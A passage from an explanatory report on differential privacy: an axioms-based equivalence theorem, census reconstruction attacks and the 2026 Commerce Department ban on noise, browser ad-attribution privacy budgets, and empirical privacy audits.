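- **Preprocessing.** Reordering the records before running an algorithm, or replacing each possible value with another according to a fixed rule, does not make it less private.
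- **No blatant violations.** If the records are varied enough that nobody could guess them in advance, a private algorithm's output must not let an adversary recover 90% of them on average.
- **Strong composition.** The privacy cost of running ℓ algorithms on the same data grows no faster than ℓ^c for some c below 1, ignoring logarithmic factors.
- **Linear scaling.** Given k times as much data, for large enough k, it is possible to do the same job at a privacy cost proportional to 1/k.

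Blanc and colleagues prove that every algorithm that is private under a measure satisfying these axioms has an (ε, δ)-DP counterpart that can do the same statistical tasks. The counterpart may need more data, but only by a polynomial factor. If c is 1/2, the best value known, and a record can take enough possible values, an algorithm that uses n records has a counterpart that uses roughly n² records. They also prove that (ε, δ)-DP satisfies all four axioms.

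The proof depends on whether an algorithm is stable, meaning that it produces similar outputs from two independent samples of the same population. An unstable algorithm's output must contain information about the particular sample. Blanc and colleagues show how an adversary could extract that information by running many copies of the algorithm on the same data, each with a different random relabelling of the possible values.

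One copy might reveal very little about which of two similar datasets is real. Blanc and colleagues show that it reveals something by constructing a chain of datasets. Each step replaces a few records, until the last dataset shares none with the first. An unstable algorithm behaves differently on the first and last datasets, so its behaviour must change noticeably across a typical step. Random relabelling makes every step statistically alike, so the algorithm's behaviour also differs noticeably between any two datasets that differ by that many records.

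The adversary can therefore use the copies to eliminate wrong datasets. After roughly n log n copies, it can find a dataset that matches about 98% of the real records. The combined release is a blatant violation, so its privacy loss must be above 1. By the preprocessing axiom, each copy has at most the privacy loss of the original algorithm. Strong composition then implies that the original's privacy loss is at least about 1/n^c, because otherwise the combined release would count as private. Any algorithm with a smaller privacy loss must be stable, and a method adapted from earlier work by Bun and colleagues turns a stable algorithm into a DP one.

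The remaining step is to bring the privacy loss of an ordinary private algorithm below that level. With m records instead of n, linear scaling reduces the loss to about n/m, while the level needed for stability falls to about 1/m^c. Since c is less than 1, the loss falls faster than the level and is low enough once m reaches n^(1/(1 − c)), which is n² for c = 1/2. If composition were only linear, both would fall at the same rate, and extra data would not help.

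Blanc and colleagues show that all four axioms are necessary by constructing a bad measure for each one they leave out.

| Axiom removed or weakened | What would count as private |
|---|---|
| Reordering records | Publishing the first half of the dataset |
| Replacing values | Publishing the whole dataset if one value makes up at least 60% of it |
| No blatant violations | Every algorithm |
| Strong composition, weakened to linear | Publishing half the records, at a cost proportional to the number published |
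| Linear scaling | The same, with the square root of that cost |

A label column that is 97% non-clicks would meet the 60% condition, so the advertiser could publish it unaltered. These measures also permit algorithms with no practical DP counterpart. For example, naming any value that occurs in a population takes only one record without a privacy requirement, but doing so with DP requires a number of records at least proportional to the square root of the number of possible values.

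The row for linear composition is especially relevant to reuse because a definition's privacy losses can add up correctly while it still allows half the people in a table to be exposed. Pure DP does not allow this, but its losses also only add up, so it does not satisfy the strong composition axiom. The theorem therefore characterises approximate DP, not pure DP.

The theorem is about tasks, not individual algorithms. An algorithm that releases an exact average can satisfy a weaker definition without satisfying DP. The theorem implies only that, with enough data, some DP algorithm can estimate the population average about as reliably. It does not cover the exact number of clicks in the advertiser's own table, because a statistical task must be about the population the records came from. Converting an algorithm to a DP one may also take an impractical amount of computing time, and even squaring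 the number of records required would turn a thousand into a million.

Bai and colleagues add that the theorem assumes independent records, so it does not apply to the correlated data for which people use Pufferfish. They also note that posterior-based definitions almost always violate the preprocessing axiom. A data holder who chooses particular secrets and priors does not treat all values alike, and may have good reason not to.

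### What "needed" can mean

A weaker definition can sometimes survive reuse. An organisation that surveys new people each time can rely on their independence, and one that controls every release can analyse the releases jointly. The advertiser could publish the parity of its click column every day without revealing anyone's label, as long as the labels were uncertain and it never published anything else that could be combined with the parity to reveal one.

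Something like differential privacy is needed when different people approve releases separately. Bai and colleagues' first theorem shows that separately approved mechanisms must have comparison tables in common. The parity and the comparisons share none, so two teams could not safely publish one each. Differential privacy gives all teams the same comparison in advance, so they do not have to coordinate.

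Blanc and colleagues' result supports the claim that, when data are plentiful, a definition satisfying their axioms cannot make many more statistical tasks possible than DP does. It does not rule out a definition that needs much less data. For an organisation with a thousand records and no way to collect a million, needing less data could matter more than the equivalence.

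## What happens when a statistical agency must publish many tables without noise?

The US Census Bureau publishes billions of statistics about 308 million people, according to the news site The Markup. By the rule of thumb in *Why Privacy Needs Composition*, that is probably enough to make a reconstruction attack possible.

US law forbids the Census Bureau to publish anything that would let a reader identify a particular person's or business's answers. For decades the Bureau met this obligation partly by adding randomness to its data, and for the 2020 census it used differential privacy. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned noise in new statistical products. The Bureau now has to protect overlapping tables by publishing less in each one.

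### Rebuilding records from census tables

From 1990 to 2010, the Bureau relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges some details between records at random before the records are counted. Desfontaines recounts in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* (2026) that the Bureau later discovered how easily someone could rebuild individual records from the published tables. The Bureau then looked for another method for 2020.

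Dinur and Nissim's theorem explains why such an attack can work. Each published count is an equation about the records behind it. Suppose a city block has six residents and the agency publishes three tables about them, none of which combines sex, age and race.

| Table | Published counts |
|---|---|
| Sex by age | 2 men, 2 women, 1 boy, 1 girl |
| Race by age | Group A: 3 adults and 2 children; group B: 1 adult |
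| Race by sex | Group A: 3 male and 2 female; group B: 1 female |

The only resident in group B is an adult according to the second table and female according to the third, so she is a woman. The other five residents must be two men, a woman, a boy and a girl, all in group A. No other set of six records fits the tables.

Real blocks usually have more residents and many more tables, so a computer has to do the search, and several sets of records may fit. The attacker then attaches names to the rebuilt records. If the tables also gave exact ages, anyone with a list of the residents' names, sexes and ages could match it to the records and often learn a person's race. Swapping leaves some doubt about the result, because a rebuilt record may contain details from a different household.

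Critics of the Bureau's reconstruction objected that an outsider could guess much of the same information from population patterns, as the classifiers in the label-DP experiments did. If 95 of a block's 100 residents are in group A, an outsider who guesses "group A" for everyone will be right 95% of the time.

The comparison should focus on people who differ from their neighbours. In this block, the guess is wrong for all five members of group B. A reconstruction that classifies everyone correctly improves overall accuracy by only 5 percentage points, but it raises accuracy for those five people from 0% to 100%. That improvement comes from the exact counts for one block, so it's hard to dismiss as knowledge about the wider population.

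Desfontaines adds that demographers have admitted that reconstructing records from census data was already common practice. He calls it an open secret that political operatives did it to help draw electoral districts in their party's favour.

### A privacy budget for the 2020 census

The Bureau measured the privacy loss of the 2020 census with zCDP, the definition whose ρ values add up across releases. *Formally Private Case Studies*, an online guide, gives the total for the file on persons as ε = 17.14 at a δ of one in ten billion. By the simple conversion formula, this corresponds to a ρ of about 2.4. (A tighter conversion allows slightly more.)

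An agency with such a budget has to decide which tables should be most accurate. In a table that puts each person in exactly one cell, changing someone's answers can lower one count by 1 and raise another by 1. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/√ρ is then enough if the table's share of the budget is ρ. The invented shares below illustrate what any division of the budget involves.

| Share of the budget for one table | ρ | Standard deviation of each count | ε for that table alone |
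|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.9 | 11.7 |
| 10% | 0.24 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| 1% | 0.024 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.0024 | 20 | 0.5 |

If the agency divided the privacy budget equally among a thousand tables, each count would typically be off by about 20. That hardly matters for a county of 100,000 people, but it makes the count for a block of 30 useless.

An ε of 17.14 is a weak guarantee for the tables as a whole. Leaving δ aside, it permits a likelihood ratio of about 28 million, enough to turn a 50% belief into near certainty. For an outsider who used only a table with a 1% share, ε would be 1.5, a much stricter limit. According to Desfontaines, the Bureau chose its parameters to publish the most useful statistics it could at an acceptable level of protection, rather than for the strength of the formal guarantee, and differential privacy preserved the most usefulness of the methods that stopped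 the reconstruction attack.

Some of the error in the published tables came from adjustments made after the noise was added. The Bureau's TopDown algorithm makes these adjustments because some noisy counts are negative. This post-processing doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but it can introduce bias. Suppose the software raised every negative count to zero. With noise of 2, an empty cell would then show 0.8 people on average, and a thousand empty cells would show about 800 people who don't exist. To keep the total correct, the software would have to subtract about 800 people from other cells.

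In a comment on *An American privacy emergency* (2026), a blog post by Dwork and colleagues, a reader named Simon Kissane doubts the 2020 count of 17 Native Americans in Kiryas Joel, a community of Satmar Hasidic Jews in New York state. The number may come from noise added for differential privacy, but it could also come from a data-entry mistake or a prank, and Kissane complains partly that users cannot tell which. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who hosts the blog, agreed that absurd-looking results are a real drawback of differential privacy and that its supporters should explain it better.

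Demographers had to learn to treat census figures as noisy measurements, which Desfontaines describes as a major change in how they work. People who draw electoral districts also had reason to worry, because they assemble districts from blocks. In a large district, the errors partly cancel. If 5,000 blocks each have independent noise of 6 people, the count for a district of 760,000 is off by about 420, or 0.06%. But the count for a village of three such blocks is off by about 10, or 20% if only 50 people live there.

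Earlier censuses also contained such errors. *There's a simple solution to the latest census fight*, a 2021 opinion article in The Boston Globe, points out that the details of swapping remain secret. Biases from swapping may have affected federal funding and district boundaries, but nobody outside the Bureau could measure or correct them. The 2020 noise was easier to object to because the Bureau made its size public.

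### The order of 4 June 2026

The new policy is the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26, 2026). It covers the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which publishes economic statistics such as figures on foreign investment. Its central rule is: "Noise infusion shall not be used for any statistical product."

The order makes coarsening the preferred method. Coarsening means publishing less detail, for example by rounding, combining groups or giving ranges. Suppression, which withholds values, is a "last resort" that the agencies may use only if the law prohibits coarsening or if coarsening would substantially defeat the accuracy or usability of the product. The order does not override any statute, so the duty of confidentiality remains.

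Under the order's definition, noise infusion involves "adding random values, or noise, to certain entries". The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) lists swapping as a form of noise infusion, even though swapping moves existing values around rather than adding random ones. It also lists synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones. The Bureau therefore can't return to swapping, its 2010 method, either.

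The order's stated purpose is accuracy, and it calls giving the public accurate and objective information a "primary objective". The Bureau says differential privacy had led to concerns that statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy, and it describes the new policy as a positive shift. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* acknowledges that how much accuracy to give up for confidentiality is partly a question for policymakers, and adds that evidence about what each method can achieve should guide the choice.

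Nathan Goldschlag, an economist who spent nearly 17 years at the Bureau, shares the aim but opposes the ban. In *A new threat to economic data*, a post for the Economic Innovation Group, he argues that statistical agencies are often too cautious. In 2022, for example, the Bureau proposed rounding wages and withholding more geographic detail in a major survey, then found less damaging alternatives after users protested. He expects that banning noise will make such restrictions more common, because noise allowed the agencies to publish detailed figures.

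The ban also goes further than an objection to the 2020 figures requires, because it rules out even noise too small to affect any practical decision. An agency could instead make differentially private statistics more accurate by raising ε, or by giving more of the budget to the tables users care about most. Jacob Oertel, another reader of the post by Dwork and colleagues, suggests doing this in public and releasing the unadjusted noisy measurements so that researchers can account for the errors themselves.

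Critics also object to how the department made the change. The order took effect at once, without public comment. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) calls this unprecedented, as far as its author knows, and Dwork and colleagues write that the order bypassed legally required procedures. However, The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026), from a coalition of data users, notes that such orders are internal directives that do not normally require public notice and comment, but reports that many data users still thought the process inadequate for such a large change.

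Dwork and colleagues attribute the order to politics. They quote an explainer from the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by White House budget director Russell Vought. The group complains that under differential privacy "it will be impossible to ascertain the status of individuals", even if the census asks about citizenship. The order does not mention citizenship. Whatever the motive, the Census Act still prohibits publishing data that identify an individual's answers.

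### Two breweries and two bottlers

Goldschlag explains the problem using County Business Patterns, an annual set of tables on employment by industry and place. If a county has one brewery, an exact count of brewery workers reveals that firm's size. If it has two, each owner can subtract their own workers from the count to learn the other's size. With a few more, the agency may withhold the count, and someone thinking of opening a brewery there loses the information.

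Dwork and colleagues add a case in which the agency coarsens every table and still discloses everything. A county has two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling company. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. Every published total covers at least two firms. Using invented employee numbers, the agency could publish the following five totals.

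| Published total | Firms included | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| A: beer-related firms in North Bend | North Bend brewery and bottler | 33 |
| B: beer-related firms in South Bend | South Bend brewery and bottler | 53 |
| C: breweries in the county | Both breweries | 39 |
| D: bottlers in the county | Both bottlers | 47 |
| E: publicly owned firms in the county | North Bend brewery, South Bend bottler | 62 |

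The first four totals do not determine any firm's size. A and B add up to 86 employees, as do C and D, so the fourth total can be calculated from the other three. If every firm has at least one employee, the North Bend brewery could have any number from 1 to 32.

The fifth total removes the uncertainty. Adding C and E counts the North Bend brewery twice, and the South Bend brewery and bottler once each. Subtracting B removes the two South Bend firms, which leaves twice the North Bend brewery's workforce:

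39 + 62 − 53 = 48.

The North Bend brewery therefore has 24 employees. Subtracting 24 from A gives 9 for the North Bend bottler, subtracting it from C gives 15 for the South Bend brewery, and subtracting it from E gives 38 for the South Bend bottler.

Each total might pass a separate review, as Monday's and Tuesday's exact click totals did. Even a joint review would have to consider what readers know. The owner of the North Bend brewery knows that it has 24 employees and can combine that figure with A, B and C to work out the other three figures without the fifth total.

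The order allows rounding, which would help. Suppose the agency rounds all five totals to the nearest ten and publishes 30, 50, 40, 50 and 60. An outsider can no longer work out the exact numbers, but can still tell that the North Bend brewery employs between 18 and 26 people. Publishing more rounded totals could narrow that range.

Rounding can also fail abruptly. Suppose an insurer publishes its count of employees with some condition, rounded to the nearest five, and the true count rises from 417 to 418 when someone joins the plan. The published count jumps from 415 to 420, which reveals the newcomer's condition to anyone who knows that nothing else changed. Most one-person increases would leave the rounded count unchanged.

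The typical error from rounding a count to the nearest five is about 1.4, the same as from Laplace noise at ε = 1. So for one count, differential privacy can formally limit disclosure without increasing the typical error. However, the error from rounding is never more than 2, while Laplace noise is occasionally much larger. Rounding also stays as accurate however many counts the agency publishes, but it protects people less with each overlapping table.

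Goldschlag describes a simpler kind of noise that County Business Patterns has used and that the order also bans. The agency multiplies each firm's employment by a random factor close to 1 before calculating any totals. If the factor for the North Bend brewery is 1.08, the same algebra gives 25.9 employees instead of 24. This hides the exact figure but still reveals the firm's approximate size, so it is much weaker than differential privacy. The errors largely cancel in totals that cover many firms.

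Outsiders can also use published figures to work out suppressed ones, and economists have done something similar with County Business Patterns. Eckert's *The Early County Business Pattern Files* describes a project that published estimates of the employment counts missing from the 1946 to 1974 tables. Researchers have good reasons to want these estimates, which are not recovered records, but the estimates suggest that a blank cell often hides less than it appears to.

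A reader of Goldschlag's post questioned whether losing one county's brewery count would harm anyone, since a prospective brewer could use averages from the country's 3,000 other counties. That is reasonable for this example, but only if figures for those counties are still published. The same reader expected the policy to cause a big loss of information for many users.

### Effects up to December 2026

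BEA applied the order within a week, publishing its statistics on new foreign investment without noise infusion on 10 June. More attention went to the effect on the American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual source of local figures on income, housing, education and health insurance. On 4 August 2026 the Census Bureau announced that it could not yet give a release date for the latest one-year ACS estimates because it was looking for methods that complied with the order.

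A month later, The Census Project (2026) wrote to Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick to express concern about the indefinite delay and ask for a solution. More than 100 organisations signed the letter, from the American Academy of Pediatrics to the National Association of Home Builders (The Census Project, *Over 100 Incredibly Diverse Organizations Write to Lutnick Critical of Delay*, 2026).

The Census Bureau then scheduled the estimates for 29 October. On 4 December, it announced that it was working towards a January 2027 release of the five-year estimates, which pool responses from 2021 to 2025. The dates for the previous year come from a conference presentation, *American Community Survey Program Updates*.

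| ACS release | Previous year's date | Date planned under the order |
|---|---|---|
| One-year estimates | 11 September 2025 | 29 October 2026 |
| One-year supplemental estimates | 4 December 2025 | 29 October 2026 |
| Five-year estimates | 29 January 2026 | January 2027 |

The main one-year estimates were therefore due almost seven weeks later in the year than before, and the Bureau connected their delay to the order. The supplemental estimates, which cover somewhat smaller places, were due five weeks earlier. The five-year estimates usually appear in December and were planned for January, but so was the previous set, so the order may not have affected their timing.

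In the October schedule, the minimum population for a place remained 65,000 for the one-year estimates and 20,000 for the supplemental ones, so the order had not raised it. But the tables for each place could still contain less detail.

The Bureau accepts that coarsening and suppression can reduce the detail it publishes, especially for small areas and small population groups. Its officials also conceded at a public session that the rule would make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*.

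The Association of Public Data Users warns in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) that rural areas could lose the most. In Kansas, for example, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 people, and even countywide figures may be hard to publish safely. A school district that plans with counts of children by single year of age might get only counts for five-year or ten-year age groups. Officials could apply to use the confidential records in a secure research facility, but the association doubts that small communities have the money or staff to do so. It reports that even critics of the 2020 methods are deeply concerned about the order.

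The association also cites reports that officials have used the order as a reason to drop some demographic questions from the 2030 census. The DC Sociological Society quotes a WIRED report on a proposed Commerce Department rule that would end collection of some data on racial minorities and LGBTQ+ people. Coarsening a table loses less information than not collecting the data, because the agency still has the answers and can publish them in another form later.

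The Bureau expects no change in release dates for many products. Most of its economic indicators already rely on suppression, and one that used noise, the Quarterly Financial Report, will return to suppression. The Bureau is still looking for a method to replace noise in County Business Patterns. Statistics it has already published will keep their noise, and outside researchers who work with its confidential data may still use noise in their own reports.

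Some noise will also remain in new products for several years. The Bureau may keep using internal files that already contain noise, as long as it adds no more. The Data Foundation's *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* reports that Census leaders expect the first fully compliant five-year ACS file in 2029. A set of statistics on jobs and commuting will keep its noise for longer than the order might suggest. It uses unemployment-insurance records from the states, and about a dozen of the states' agreements with the Bureau require noise.

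The five-year ACS files will test whether the Bureau can protect overlapping releases without noise. Each file shares four years of responses with the previous one. If both contained exact counts of respondents, subtracting the earlier count from the later one would give the difference between the newest year's count and the count for the year that dropped out. This subtraction is harder with the ACS because it publishes weighted estimates from a sample, and outsiders usually don't know who responded. But the Bureau will still have to account for the overlap when deciding how much detail to include in each file.

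The Census Bureau describes census data as the hardest to protect because of their scale and detail. It had planned to use differential privacy again for the 2030 census, but it now intends to publish a set of demonstration tables in mid-2027 and ask for public comments before it settles on a method.

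## What does the guarantee cost, and what are empirical estimates still for?

Differential privacy limits how many questions can be answered from a table before its privacy budget runs out. Suppose the advertiser allows its click table a total ε of 1 and uses 0.1 on each monthly report. By simple addition, nothing is left after ten months. The advertiser must then stop publishing or let the total rise, unless it planned for more reports and added more noise to each.

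A few large totals remain useful with the extra noise. Spreading an ε of 1 over ten years of monthly reports requires Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 170 clicks, which hardly matters in a total of 30,000. But a dashboard that answers 1,000 questions a day gives 365,000 answers in a year. With the same ε, Gaussian noise, zCDP accounting and a δ of one in a million, each answer would typically be off by about 3,200 clicks, making it useless for a website where 200 people clicked.

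Letting ε rise keeps the answers accurate, but the guarantee soon means very little. At a total ε of 10, Wu and colleagues' general limit on an adversary's advantage is above 0.999. For a label with two values, the advantage can never exceed 0.5, so the limit gives no information once ε passes about 1.1. The limit on the posterior remains informative at higher values of ε, but at ε = 10 it allows a belief to rise from 50% to 99.995%.

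As with the two hospitals, there may also be nobody who knows the total ε. If 20 organisations hold Dana's data and each stays within ε = 1, her overall guarantee is only ε = 20, and none of them has a list of what the others have published.

### A budget kept in the browser

One way to get a common account is to keep it on the user's device. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, is drafting a system of this kind for measuring which ads lead to sales. The ad and the sale are usually on different sites, so advertisers have relied on cookies to track people between them.

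Under W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), the browser stores a record of the ads a person sees, which is the information to be kept secret. When the person buys something, the shop can request a report. The browser then searches its record for relevant ads and encrypts the result so that the shop cannot read it. The shop collects reports from many customers and sends them to an aggregation service, which adds them up and returns only noisy totals.

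The browser deducts the privacy loss from a budget before it produces a report. Each shop has a separate budget for each week's ads. The accounting method comes from *Cookie Monster* (2024) and bases each device's deduction on what its own data contribute, rather than on the worst case.

In an example from *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a shop has a budget of 0.5 for each week. A customer who saw relevant ads in weeks 1 and 2 buys something in week 3, and the shop requests a report at ε = 0.2. The purchase is worth half the maximum value the shop has set, so the browser deducts 0.1 from the budgets for weeks 1 and 2, and nothing from week 3. It deducts nothing for a customer who never saw a relevant ad.

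After five such purchases, the shop has no budget left for week 1, and the browser omits that week's ads from further reports. This makes the shop's totals too low, but the shop can't tell that anything is missing because it still receives an encrypted report.

Each week's ads have their own budget, so measurement can continue indefinitely. W3C calls the choice of a week largely arbitrary. A longer period would let browsers offer a larger budget at the same overall rate of privacy loss, but a shop could use up the budget early and then learn nothing until the next period.

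The weekly renewal also narrows the guarantee. In the example, the guarantee limits what the shop can learn about any one week's ads to ε = 0.5. If Dana sees ads for debt advice all year, the same pattern appears in her data every week, and by the reasoning behind group privacy the limit for the whole pattern is 52 × 0.5 = 26. Her phone and laptop have separate budgets, which could double that limit.

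Users could accidentally renew a budget by clearing their browsing history, because the browser must then also delete its budget records, which show which sites they visited. The draft therefore makes the browser turn off measurement for the affected sites for the rest of the period, so that no shop can use the same budget twice.

### Where separate budgets fail

Tholoniat and colleagues prove that giving each site its own budget is not safe, even if the sites do not share their results.

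Suppose a shoe shop and a hat shop bid for the same ad space. The shoe shop's measurements show that its ads work well, so it bids more, and Dana sees fewer ads for hats. The hat shop's data now depend on the shoe shop's results, which depended on what Dana did earlier. The hat shop can therefore learn something about her that is not counted against its own privacy budget. In the worst case, this uncounted privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of other sites.

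Adding a shared limit to the separate budgets creates another leak. Suppose many sites each make a first measurement and send a follow-up query only if the result is high. The shared limit is then more likely to run out when the true value is high. A new site can learn about that value from whether its own request succeeds, even if it has never communicated with the other sites.

A single global budget for all sites avoids both problems because it counts everything the sites learn together. But it has to be much larger than one site's budget, or a few sites would use it up. In the *Big Bird* example it is 4, which allows a 50% belief to rise to 98%, compared with 62% for a single site's budget of 0.5. W3C concedes that the assumptions behind the per-site guarantee cannot hold in practice, and that the global budget is too large to give meaningful protection by itself. W3C keeps the per-site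 budgets as the main protection and the global one as a fallback.

An attacker could also exhaust the shared global budget deliberately. With the figures in the example, a malicious site could do this in one visit by redirecting the visitor through eight sham shops, each of which uses its full 0.5. Honest shops would then receive empty reports for that week's ads. Tholoniat and colleagues propose quotas for each site that shows ads and each site that requests reports, and a cap of two or three on how many new sites can start using budget after a single click or other user action. An attacker would then need many real actions by many real users, however many sham shops it owned. W3C's draft has adopted this design.

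### Browser and phone systems in 2026

W3C's system was still a working draft in September 2026. *Intent to Prototype* (Chromestatus, 2025) announced that Chrome's developers planned to build a test version, and Tholoniat and colleagues have added their budget manager to a prototype in Firefox.

Chrome already had a system for the same purpose, the Attribution Reporting API, which Busa-Fekete and colleagues cited in 2024. Google announced in October 2025 that it would retire the API. Google's *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* gives low adoption as one reason. *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Lin, 2025) adds that Chrome had decided to keep third-party cookies, so advertisers could still measure sales across sites without the API.

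Chrome marked the API for removal in version 144 and planned to remove it in version 150. On 11 June 2026, Lin reported that 19.7% of page loads still used it, about the same share as when the plan was announced. Adoption could still be low, because a small number of advertising companies had put their scripts on many sites. Lin proposed replacing the API's code with an empty substitute in version 152. The service that computed its summary reports was due to close in December 2025.

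Apple's AdAttributionKit, for iPhone and iPad apps, returns more detail about an ad as more people install the advertised app because of it. Apple's *Measuring ad performance with AdAttributionKit* calls this crowd anonymity. Like suppressing small counts, a crowd threshold alone does not limit what many reports reveal together. *WWDC 26* (2026), a post by Adjust, which sells ad measurement, reports that Apple announced no major changes to the system in 2026.

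Chrome's decision shows a practical drawback of privacy budgets. Systems that use them have to compete with cookies, which give advertisers exact data on individuals without a usage limit.

### What an audit can find

One reason to measure risk is that realistic risks can be far below the general limits. For randomized response on one dataset, the general limit was 0.46 and the realistic risk was 0.00095. An advertiser that considered only the general limit might add unnecessary noise or cancel a harmless release.

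Measurement can also expose faulty software. Suppose the advertiser's program should apply randomized response at ε = 1, which flips 26.9% of the labels, but a programming error makes it flip only 5%. An auditor with the true labels could compare 10,000 rows and find about 500 changes, which corresponds to an ε of about 2.9. The proof that randomized response satisfies label DP would not have revealed the error, because it doesn't check whether the program implements the algorithm correctly.

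A proof gives an upper limit on ε, while an audit gives a lower limit. If the audit's limit is above the claimed ε, the claim is false. If it is below, the program may be correct, or the auditor's attack may be too weak to reveal an error.

A trained model is harder to audit because it doesn't contain a column of labels to compare. Most audits alter the training data, by leaving out random records or adding artificial ones, and test whether an attacker can detect the change. Altering the data takes a lot of engineering work in a large company and can make the model worse. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, by researchers at Meta, describes an audit that leaves the training data unchanged and runs entirely after training.

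The auditor needs a second model that did not learn from the labels under test, such as an earlier version of the same model. The auditor draws a substitute label for each row from this second model's predictions. If the second model gives Dana a 20% chance of clicking, her substitute label is a click one time in five. The auditor then tosses a coin and shows the attacker either her real label or the substitute. The attacker can use both models to guess which label it was shown, and may skip difficult rows.

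If the trained model has learned only general patterns, the attacker should be right about half the time. But suppose the model has partly memorised that Dana clicked, and gives a 35% chance that she did. If the attacker sees a click, the difference between 35% and 20% suggests that the label is real. The attacker also prefers to guess about unexpected labels, such as this click. If it sees a non-click, the real and substitute labels are probably the same, so neither model would help much.

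Because the baseline is 50% for every row, the auditor can convert the attacker's success into a value of ε. With perfect substitutes, pure label DP at ε = 1 limits the attacker's expected accuracy to 73.1%, so if the attacker got 800 out of 1,000 guesses right, the auditor could confidently reject a claim of ε = 1. The paper uses a more refined calculation that also allows for a positive δ.

The test assumes that nobody can tell a real label from a substitute without the trained model. If the second model is poor, the attacker may be able to tell them apart anyway, and the audit will then overstate the leakage. The researchers' theorem can correct for a known difference between the real and substitute labels, but the difference is hard to estimate. They recommend treating it as zero when the second model is the best one available.

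They tested several training algorithms on the Criteo click data and trained the second model on the previous day's clicks. The table gives the range of results across the algorithms.

| Claimed ε | ε measured by the audit |
|---|---|
| No protection | 1.31 to 1.60 |
| 8 | 1.26 to 1.48 |
| 4 | 1.04 to 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.52 to 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.34 to 0.61 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 |

The results were similar to those of an existing audit that tests for membership. On the CIFAR10 photographs, the measured values were 2.13 to 2.53 with no protection and 0.43 to 0.90 at a claimed ε of 1.

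The first row of the table is the most useful for judging the method. A model trained without any privacy protection has no finite ε, yet the audit measured only about 1.5. If a company claimed ε = 1 but had forgotten to add the noise, an audit like this would probably reveal the mistake, but it could go unnoticed if the company had claimed ε = 4, because 1.5 is well within that claim. A measured value of 1.3 therefore does not mean that the model's true ε is close to 1.3.

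The researchers attribute the gap partly to their attack, which uses only the finished model's predictions and not the intermediate steps of training. The theoretical ε may also overstate the real loss, and the conversion from accuracy to ε is less precise at high values. For randomized response on artificial data, where the loss is known exactly, the audit's estimates were close to the true ε when it was between 1 and 4.

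### Estimating several releases as one

The advantage estimates of Busa-Fekete and colleagues fail when someone analyses each release separately. But their definitions apply to any mechanism, and several releases together are formally one mechanism with a longer output, so the advertiser could calculate the adversary's posterior from all the releases at once.

The five partners each receive a fresh copy of the click column with randomized response at ε = 1. For a typical person with a 3% prior, a single copy never changes the adversary's guess, so five separate estimates all give an additive advantage of zero. In a joint estimate, the guess does change if all five copies show a click, which happens for about 7,600 people in the table, 82% of whom really clicked. The joint advantage is 0.0049 for a typical person and 0.10 for Dana, who has a 20% prior. The general limit at a total ε of 5 is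 0.99, so the joint estimate is a much better measure of the risk from this adversary.

This calculation is easy because each copy's likelihood ratio depends only on the person's own label. It is much harder with exact counts. One export in bags of eight divides the table into 125,000 separate problems, each with 256 possible sets of labels. A second export in reshuffled bags links these problems because each new bag takes its members from several old ones. Practically the whole table soon becomes one problem, with far too many possible sets of labels to check individually.

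The estimate also requires a complete list of releases. If the advertiser overlooks a sixth copy from randomized response, its estimate of the adversary's odds for Dana can be off by at most a factor of e. But if it overlooks Monday's exact total, it can estimate almost no risk when disclosure is certain. Joint estimates are therefore most reliable for mechanisms that already satisfy differential privacy.

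The advertiser may have records of past releases, but not of future ones. Before publishing in February, it can calculate what January's and February's reports reveal together. If they reveal too much, it can cancel February's report, but it can't take back January's. If it cancels a report only when the real labels would make it revealing, the cancellation itself reveals something about those labels, as happens when the shared limit runs out. The advertiser's records may also never include other organisations' releases.

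Finally, the prior has to be right for combinations of labels as well as for each label separately. An adversary who knows that Dana and her relatives always have the same label would learn more from five copies of the column than we calculated above.

A single agency that plans a fixed set of tables can meet most of these requirements. In the county with two breweries and two bottlers, software could find every set of employee counts that fits the planned totals. Many sets fit the first four totals but only one fits all five, so the agency could drop the fifth before publishing. This check requires an assumption about what readers already know, such as an owner's knowledge of their own workforce. It doesn't require a prior, but the agency would need one to calculate how likely each remaining value is.

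The result holds only if no releases are added to the set later. An agency could meet this condition for a one-off survey by sealing the records after publishing the tables, provided nobody else publishes statistics from the same records. The condition is harder to meet for the American Community Survey, because its five-year files overlap and the Census Bureau would have to plan each one together with those that follow it.

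### Which tool answers which question

| Question | Tool | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| How much can all our releases reveal about one person's data, whatever outsiders know? | Composition theorem | The privacy parameters of every release |
| How much would a typical outsider gain from this release? | Advantage estimate | A good estimate of η(x), and no other releases from the same data |
| Does the software provide the protection it claims? | Audit | The true labels and a strong attack |
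| Can we publish this fixed set of tables without noise? | Joint estimate | A complete list of releases and a correct account of what outsiders know |

The advertiser could use a composition theorem to set a total for the year, then use advantage estimates to choose between mechanisms that fit within it. It could audit the software before the first release and after every change to the code. A low estimate or audit result would not justify raising the total, because a partner with better data, or next month's report, could make it wrong.
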